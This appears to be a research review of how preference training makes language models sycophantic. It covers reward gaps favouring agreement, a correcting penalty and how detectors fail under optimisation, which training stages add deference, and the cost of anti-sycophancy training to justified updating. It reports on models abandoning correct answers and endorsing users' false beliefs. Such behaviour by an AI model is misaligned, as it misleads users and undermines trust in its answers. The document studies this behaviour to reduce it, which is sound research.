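Here U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Since U depends only on rank, a reward of 3 helps an exceptional correction no more than a reward of 0.6 would. In the example, such corrections make up 0.7% of all answers, so 32 draws usually contain none. Best-of-32 would select an agreeing answer about 80% of the time, whereas training to the exact solution with β = 0.25 would nearly eliminate agreement. The two methods often move a model in the same direction, but we can't always predict the effect of one by testing the other.

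### What raters have to prefer

The gap in average rewards comes from what raters choose. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, cannot create it. The paper therefore considers mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is

B = average of log[P/(1 − P)] over mixed pairs

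If the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, log[P/(1 − P)] is the difference in reward between the two answers. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, B then equals the gap Δ. If B is positive, weak optimisation will increase agreement.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 62% of the time, for a log-odds of 0.5. The other 10% are grovelling and win only 0.5% of the time, for a log-odds of −5.3. Agreement then wins 56% of mixed pairs, but the grovelling answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds, B, is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5.3 = −0.08.

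Itai Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority is, but with a large majority it would take implausible numbers. If 95% of agreeing answers won 95% of their comparisons, B would be negative only if the other 5% won fewer than one in 10²⁴ of theirs, a probability too small for any real set of comparisons to reveal. A large majority is therefore strong evidence of a reward gap, even though a narrow one is a poor guide to the direction.

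Preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula cause a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, raters prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. The best-fitting rewards in that example favour correction by 0.07, although B is 0.32 in favour of agreement. The paper limits the damage with a bound:

Δ ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For B = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 4.5 percentage points.

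### The smallest correcting penalty

Developers could remove the cause by collecting less biased comparisons, but Itai Shapira and colleagues think this is often infeasible. They instead look for a tuned model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result. They prove that exactly one such model exists, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief.

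The size of the penalty follows from the condition for amplification. Subtracting λ multiplies the average weight of agreeing answers by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its original level when

exp(−λ/β) m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ gives

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. In the first example m₁/m₀ is e², so λ = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The penalty equals the reward gap and restores agreement to 30%. The two differ when rewards vary within each group. In the example with exceptional corrections, the gap is 0.47, but the penalty is only 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.25.

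The penalty is a minimal correction because it changes the balance between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, without affecting the relative probabilities within either group. If RLHF has made clear corrections more likely than rambling ones, they stay more likely.

The proposed penalty also leaves the reference model's 30% agreement in place, because it only prevents tuning from adding sycophancy. A penalty of 1 in the first example would reduce agreement to about 5%, but it would move the model further from the ordinary RLHF result. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. This penalty would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

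### How often rewards tilt towards agreement

The experiments used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' SycophancyEval. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges an answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

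Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrective ones for 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrective answers had the higher average reward for most prompts, so weak optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those. However, a minority of prompts with large reward gaps could still outweigh the rest in the overall effect.

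To test the prediction, the researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the group where agreement earned a higher reward, and less often in the other group. Since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, the result mainly confirms that gaps measured on answers written to instruction carry over to a model's ordinary answers. The experiment involved no new raters, so the step from raters' preferences to rewards depends on the theorems. The team did not test the penalty.

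They also compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with a version trained with PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic across all the prompts. Both versions came already trained from an open-source project, so the researchers did not control the reward that led to the increase.

The two instructions may have affected more than agreement. A model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging and hedges less, and a reward model may score that style higher regardless of content. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of false belief, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

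Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided much of the style problem by varying what the user said while keeping the answer options the same. They tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, and kept only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Part of the bias therefore comes from agreement itself, even in reward models that can otherwise identify the right answer.

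### Users who rate answers to their own questions

Raters might reward agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT. Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this.

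Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly support the conjecture. The 23.4-point gap in favour of agreement with invalid moral claims came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for less agreeable answers. Across all claims, however, the gap on Chatbot Arena was 8.6 points, smaller than in HH-RLHF, whose crowd workers judged answers as if the requests were their own. The datasets also differ in their questions, participants and instructions. A clean test would randomly assign the same answers to be rated by either the person who wrote the prompt or a stranger.

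Independent raters would also help only with mistakes they don't share. If most people hold a misconception, an independent rater is likely to hold it too.

Itai Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI supervision. That would help only if the replacement were less biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as evaluators favoured sycophantic answers in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models trained on existing preference data were closer to the human figure.

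Written rules can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness into grading instructions. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. For each of 20 values, they did one run with instructions that promoted the value and another with instructions that promoted its opposite.

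After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was on average 0.34 percentage points higher in the runs that promoted the values. After 1,000 steps it was 2.95 points higher (39.88% versus 36.93%), and it was higher for all 20 values. As the theory predicts, the bias in the reward led to a bias in behaviour that grew with training, though the effect was small. The researchers had searched for values likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, inappropriate agreement was higher for some and lower for others.

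### The difficulty of detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, developers need to know during training whether an answer endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. Both are hard to judge when a user only hints at a belief or an answer avoids the issue. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared GPT-4o's agreement labels for 300 responses with those of three human annotators. GPT-4o matched the annotators' majority label 81.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time on average.

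In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labelled 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less, at 0.46, on whether the user had given any cue for the model to follow.

Even a fairly good detector can fail when a model is optimised against it. Suppose that in the first example it catches 80% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction. The answers it misses keep their full reward, so training makes them more common. With β = 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 49%. An unlimited penalty would eliminate every agreeing answer the detector catches, but the ones it misses would still grow to 39% of all answers. With β = 0.1, they would reach 93%. A detector's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to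 how well the penalty will work, a danger that Itai Shapira and colleagues warn of in general terms.

### Penalties in practice

The paper cites an earlier experiment as evidence that a single penalty works. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers from the activity of the reward model itself. They then replaced the reward R with

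R − λS

where S is the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward, which kept the reward the stronger influence.

They applied Sharma and colleagues' feedback test to poems. Using best-of-N with up to 32 answers, they measured how much more often the feedback became positive for a poem the user liked than for one the user disliked. As N increased, this difference grew with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and shrank with the penalty.

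A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have failed to learn to favour flattery because its training data contained no direct human preferences, or because the model was too small. This exception fits Itai Shapira's analysis, in which optimisation increases agreement only if the reward favours it.

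The experiment gives weaker support for penalising agreement with false beliefs. It tested opinions about poems, which are not false, and the researchers only selected among finished answers without training a model against the probe. One of the probe's four training sets also contained feedback on other poems, so the test resembled its training data. A probe trained only on opinion questions would have penalised all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round, so Papadatos and Freedman added examples in which the user was right. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to remove the agreement signal from their five reward models. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

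A penalty on individual answers can also fail to address the source of sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that neither such a penalty nor filtering the data helped against sycophancy that arose during DPO. Very few of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* likewise traces sycophantic agreement to neutral data. If no answer in a training pair endorses a false belief, a penalty on endorsement has no effect. In the first paper, penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction associated with sycophancy prevented the increase and preserved the other gains from DPO.

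Reinforcement learning can apply a penalty to more answers because the model generates new ones throughout training, but the answers must differ for the penalty to be useful. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) combines an agreement penalty with rewards for following the evidence and resisting pressure, and compares six answers at a time. If all six are sycophantic, they receive similar scores and contribute little to training.

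In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did not need a detector. Their model answers a true-or-false question many times while a user presses for one side, and with each answer it predicts how all the answers will split. The reward is higher for an answer that is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "false" but every prediction was 40%, each "false" answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and each "true" answer scores about −0.41. A second part of the reward favours accurate predictions.

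This training reduced the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It needs no correct answers or human ratings, but it uses considerably more computing power than the alternatives the researchers tested. Their explanation also rests on the strong assumption that the model's samples act like respondents who have private information and try to maximise their scores. A related reward that uses no predictions worked too, so Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more. Both rewards depend on the model's own beliefs, so they provide no incentive to correct a misconception the model shares with the user.

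## Which stage of training adds deference, 2026

A reward that favours agreement can explain why a model defers more after preference-based fine-tuning, but not how much it deferred before. The 2023 dispute over base models had not settled that question. In 2026, several teams compared open models at successive stages of training and disagreed about the stage at which deference begins.

### Seven misleading cues

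Gupta and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. In the simplest of the seven kinds of cue, the user says which answer they believe. Two others insert an irrelevant argument or an irrelevant but true fact. Three precede the question with worked examples that contain wrong answers or a misleading pattern. The last is a fake earlier reply in which the assistant picked the wrong answer. Only the first kind tests sycophancy in the usual sense, while the rest test more broadly how easily the prompt sways a model.

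A model "flipped" on a question if it chose the correct letter without the cue and the cue's letter with it. It "resisted" if it chose the correct letter both times. The researchers dropped questions that the model got wrong without a cue. The flip rates in the table are the number of flips divided by the total number of flips and resisted cases.

| Model | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
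|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

Four of the base models flipped on only 0.2% to 4% as many questions as their tuned versions did. The flip rates are somewhat closer together because far fewer questions counted toward the base models' rates. For example, Llama's base model flipped or resisted in 3,173 cases, compared with 12,686 for its tuned version.

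When Yao and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:", the same Llama base model got 64% of questions right on the MMLU test, close to the tuned version's 67%. The model could evidently answer such questions, but the prompts in the flip test did not elicit the answers. A model that gave the same letter every time would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never flip. Some of the base models' resistance may therefore be a failure to do the task.

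Yao and colleagues also got a different result for suggestions placed before the question. They measured a model's lead, which is the log probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and how much of this lead the suggestion removed. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 60% to the right answer and 20% to the suggested wrong one, a lead of ln 3, or 1.1. A tuned model that assigns them 98% and 1% has a lead of 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by the same amount, 2, changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's.

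By this measure, suggestions moved every base model, and a professor's suggestion moved it more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Tuned models were much more confident in their answers and so flipped less often than their base versions, the reverse of what Gupta's team found. Some of the movement isn't deference, since merely mentioning that B was an option had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

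Qwen was the only model whose base version gave way more than its tuned version in the flip test. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. They could not test whether this caused the result. If it did, a base model can pick up an assistant's habits before anyone tunes it.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved versions of 30 models. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's first reply, had the user state the opposite view, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as data containing instructions entered the later part of pre-training. In Apertus v1, the difference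 stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. Other things changed at the same time, so the timing suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

### Directions in the model's internal activity

To look for the source of flipping inside the models, Gupta and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the point where it was about to answer. For each kind of cue and each set of questions, they averaged the activity over the flipped cases and over the resisted cases and took the difference:

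d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

The result is a direction, d, in the space of possible activity. The further a prompt's activity lies along d, the more it resembles the cases in which the model gave way. To check that a direction was not peculiar to one set of questions, it was built from the other sets and tested on the one left out. The test measured the chance that a random flipped case scored higher than a random resisted one, which is 0.5 for a useless direction. The averages for the five tuned models ranged from 0.69 to 0.82.

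Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the researchers used labels from the tuned models instead. They gave each base model the prompts on which its tuned version had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activity also separated the two groups. The tuned model might flip on harder questions, which would separate the groups even without a cue, so the researchers repeated the test with the cue removed as a control.

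In the four base models that rarely flipped, adding the cue improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09. The user's explicit suggestion produced the largest improvement, 0.17, while five of the other cues averaged 0.03. Tuned models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, and Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that tuning strengthens the signal three to five times. The comparison is uneven because it measures the base models against the control without a cue and the tuned models against chance.

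With borrowed labels, this probe could also find little in a base model that defers often but on different questions. Huang and Cai report such a mismatch in most of the models they followed, where behaviour before tuning predicted little about which questions the finished model would give way on. The version saved after DPO predicted this well, and a model tuned differently from the same base predicted it much less well.

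The directions influence answers, but subtracting them left most of the errors in place. When Gupta's team subtracted the direction from a tuned model's activity as it answered, the correct answer returned in 7% of flipped cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen, with the other three models in between. A random direction of the same strength recovered under 5%. The team had set the strength so that at least 90% of the resisted cases stayed correct. They also found no single direction for deference. In Llama, the direction for a user's suggestion and the one for a fake earlier reply were somewhat opposed.

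The team tested OLMo-2's training stages separately. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and the direction at that stage was already close to the final one. In this family, most of the susceptibility to these cues appeared before preference training. The test covered only single-letter answers without reasoning and did not include challenges to an answer the model had already given.

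### A strong teacher and a weak one

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia, tests those challenges on 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the figure almost unchanged, at 33%.

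In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Nobody judged the two answers, because the strong model's was assumed to be better. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 38% of the time, compared with 21% for one trained only on the other large group of pairs, in which GPT-4.1 had picked the better answer from a pool of models.

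The formula behind DPO suggests why. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the strong and the weak teacher give to an answer y. For two answers to the same prompt, the log-odds that the strong teacher wrote y₁ and the weak one y₂, and not the other way round, are

log[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards whatever the strong teacher does more often than the weak one, whether that is giving better answers or showing some unrelated habit.

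Deference was one such habit. In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, a ratio of about 22.5, with a natural logarithm of 3.1. If the reward learned from ordinary prompts carries over to conversations with an objection, giving way has a high reward even though no preference pair contains an example of it. That would also explain how the student could become more sycophantic than either teacher.

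To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' deference rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A teacher's own deference rate mattered less. OLMo-2-7B deferred 46% of the time and a larger OLMo-2 deferred 27% of the time, but the student trained with this pair deferred only 18% of the time.

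The pairing of Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-4B is an exception to the correlation. Qwen3-14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% versus 6.7%), so choosing its answers should not have increased deference, but the student's rate rose to 24.5%. With the teachers' roles swapped, it fell to 6.6%. The stronger teacher was usually also the more deferential one, so part of the correlation may reflect some other difference that comes with ability.

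### Reversed labels, other objectives and plain imitation

When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the weak model's answers became the preferred ones, the student gave way only 0.6% of the time. The prompts and answers were unchanged, which is strong evidence that the direction of the contrast matters.

However, reversal does not solve the problem. The student's accuracy on the full MMLU test was 56% after supervised fine-tuning but then fell to 39%, partly because the student had picked up the weak teacher's long-winded style and often ran out of space before giving an answer letter. When the user's objection named a particular wrong answer, the student still accepted it 82% of the time.

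Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised deference to between 32% and 45%, at least as much as DPO did. After training with two of them, APO-Down and IPO, the model often gave no readable second answer, so those figures are less certain. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised deference to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Olmo 3's developers had found that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers taught the model skills that imitation did not, and this contrast evidently also made the model more deferential.

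### Agreement without examples of agreement

Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for conversations like those in their test. Only 4% had more than one turn, and only 11 pairs contained a factual correction by the user. In those 11, the user mostly asked the model to add something it had missed, and both answers made the change.

A model might still have learned a general rule that agreeing is good, as in Itai Shapira and colleagues' account of biased rewards. To check, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to grade how far every answer endorsed the user's view. Endorsement appeared in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed the user's view, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time if the view was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. A model that learned its rule from these examples should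 have become better at telling true claims from false ones.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that sycophancy must begin with raters who reward it. Itai Shapira's mathematics still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. In Olmo 3, the reward for deferring apparently came from a difference between two other models, which nobody had intended Olmo 3 to learn.

The grader read only the text, so it could have missed subtler differences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) measured preference data from Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3, along an internal direction associated with sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers lay further along that direction, on average, than the rejected ones. A slight tilt toward sycophancy spread over the whole dataset would fit both findings.

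It would also explain why Blank's team could not filter the problem out. They ranked pairs by how closely the contrast between the two answers matched the change that DPO had made in the model's activity. The same technique had earlier removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but deference did not fall even after they deleted 60,000 pairs. Just 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two teachers were enough to raise it to 31%.

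### The Tülu exception and the wording of the objection

Tülu 3 went through the same stages with the opposite result. On Blank's test, the 8-billion-parameter version gave way 11.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after reinforcement learning. A varied pool of models wrote the answers for its preference pairs, and a GPT model judged them. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, the rate rose to 27%. DPO can raise or lower deference in the same model, depending on which models write the answers. Blank and colleagues recommend teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy, though they tested only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

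Yao's team, which used the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," also found that Tülu 3's rate of giving up answers peaked after supervised fine-tuning and that DPO then lowered it. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage. Most of the three base models the team could test gave up few answers under this objection, particularly high-confidence ones.

The stage that seems responsible also depends on what the user says. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 accepted that answer 97.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO could barely raise the rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, likewise found that how models rank when responding to a stated opinion barely predicts how they rank when the user disputes an answer.

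Yang and colleagues argue that preference-based fine-tuning plays only a secondary role. They ran three existing tests on the same two model families and on SmolLM3. The first counts correct answers that a model abandons under increasingly forceful rebuttals, the second uses the opinion questions of 2022, and the third averages several measures from ELEPHANT. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

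| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

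In all nine test-model pairings, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four pairings, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The evidence that deference comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning is strongest for social sycophancy, where that stage produced by far the largest increase. It is weaker for opinions, where chance gives a score of about 50%. Counting only the portion above chance, Tülu 3's score after supervised fine-tuning was 83% of its score after DPO.

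The small rise from 60.5 to 63.8 on the rebuttal test contradicts Blank's result less directly than it appears to, because the test's rebuttals include justifications and citations. A model that keeps its answer when asked only "Are you sure?" may already change it in response to these rebuttals after supervised fine-tuning. The base models' high scores, which conflict with Yao's results, are also less certain because these models often produced malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out.

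Olmo 3's deference on opinions increased most in its last training stage, reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as training with checkable rewards, but a language model graded conversations, and its grades may have introduced preferences.

Raters' preferences may have entered the supervised stage as well. Stronger models, already tuned on preferences by their own developers, wrote much of the example data for all three families. A habit that a model learned by imitating those examples could therefore have started with the stronger model's raters. Yang and colleagues could not trace it that far back because the developers of the stronger models have not published their training data.

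## Whether less agreement also means fewer justified changes of mind, 2026

A model that never changed its answer would do well on most tests of sycophantic agreement, even though it would also fail to correct real mistakes that users pointed out. Yang and colleagues, for instance, counted only changes from right to wrong. Several teams in 2026 therefore also measured in-context updating, which means revising an answer because of information given in the conversation.

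In October 2026, Itai Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference on factual questions is a failure of in-context updating more than an attempt to win the user's approval. In their view, the model gives the user's remark too much weight as evidence. Training a model to resist users could then also make it less willing to accept good corrections.

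### The same false claim from different sources

The team tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another language model rated most plausible. The sentence attributed the claim to the user, to someone the user had asked, or to a trusted source such as a professor or a textbook.

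Claims from every kind of source changed some answers, and trusted sources changed far more of them than the user did. When the user reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when they called the tool themselves. This is hard to explain if models defer only to please the user. However, the user's own belief had more influence than the same belief from an unnamed third party.

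Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate, at stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. Following a reliable source can be sensible even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has five options, a model gives one wrong option a probability of 10%, and an independent source then names that option. If the source is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks another option at random, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 80%. A source that is right half the time raises it to 31%. One that is right 20% of the time leaves it at 10%, because a random guess would be just as accurate. Itai Shapira's team therefore judges a change of mind by the support available at the time, though they don't assume that models follow Bayes' rule.

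In another test, the user and a second source backed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer usually sided with whichever seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

The same process can help a model when the user is right. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store a user's beliefs from earlier conversations. When the stored belief was correct, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of science questions.

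### An answer the user never sees

To look for approval-seeking directly, Itai Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used two versions of the prompt, one in which the user would see the answer and might respond, and one in which only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both versions.

To check whether the models had ignored these instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and added a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. These checks make the result good evidence against the idea that the models flatter only when they expect to benefit from it.

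It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. Both versions said that only factual correctness counted, so neither offered a reward for pleasing the user. But a habit learned from raters' approval could also persist when no rater is judging the answers.

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) identified directions in models' internal activity associated with addressing someone. Strengthening these directions made two tuned models more sycophantic, and weakening them made the models less so. The effect was significant in 112 of 120 comparisons, but in only 4 of 64 for the matching base models. One direction also increased social sycophancy, raising by 31 percentage points the rate at which the tuned Gemma-2-9B validated people in Reddit quarrels.

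Sun and colleagues also trained two base models on conversations that labelled the user "John". The models were about as sycophantic when the user was given any of five other names. The private-grader prompts still contained a user's message, so a habit of accommodating whoever is speaking would have affected both versions of the audience test.

### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Itai Shapira's team then compared how often each model adopted a suggestion from the user with how often it adopted one from a trusted source. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so the figures combine harmful and helpful changes.

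Opus 5 resisted most suggestions, whether they came from the user or a trusted source. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic by that measure. It adopted a trusted source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The source made more difference for Sonnet 5, which adopted the trusted source's suggestion 20 percentage points more often than the user's, compared with 6 points for Opus 5.

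Confidence could explain the difference between the two, since a model that is surer of its answers would resist any suggestion. The researchers therefore also tried to make each model less sycophantic without retraining it. They used system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in two open models, steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity. As the models became less sycophantic, they also followed trusted sources less, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in the open ones.

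Telling Llama-3.1-8B to avoid being overly agreeable also lowered its accuracy on the ordinary MMLU test from 57.0% to 35.9%, although those questions contained no user opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering. The direction meant to reduce sycophancy captured agreement in general, and under a neutral prompt it reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 30%.

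### Removing 1,000 weights

These correlations do not show that the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. To test this, Itai Shapira's team removed some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and scored every weight w by the average of

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is minus the log probability of the sycophantic answer. The score estimates how much ℓ would rise if w became zero, so a high score marks a weight that helps to produce such answers. The team spared the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Each model has billions of weights, and the examples used for the selection contained no trusted sources.

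After the removal, user pressure changed 38% of Llama's correct answers, down from 57%, and 29% of Qwen's, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
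| Trusted source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Trusted source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, trusted corrections lost 53% of their influence, while users' mistakes lost only 35%. In Qwen, corrections lost 25% and mistakes lost 42%, so the removal was partly selective. Both models kept most of their general abilities. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, which suggests that they could still use context in general.

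The team also repeated the selection using only claims from trusted sources. About 39% of the weights selected in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. With new examples of sycophancy, the overlap was 85% and 70%, and with examples of plain factual recall it was about 1%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore rely on some of the same weights, but many of the weights they use appear to be separate.

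### The cost of training against pressure

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) measures the drawbacks of anti-sycophancy training. It distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a correct answer although the user offers no evidence, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure, and the updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

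Before any extra training, all four open models tested corrected fewer mistakes when the evidence came as the user's opinion than when it came as a reference note. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correction rate was 53.9% with user opinions and 60.7% with reference notes. A mainly sycophantic model should have shown the opposite pattern.

The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Updating on evidence fell most when Llama-3.1-8B judged whether claims were true or false. On that task, training against pressure cut yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as reference notes and by 48.9 points when it was in the user's voice.

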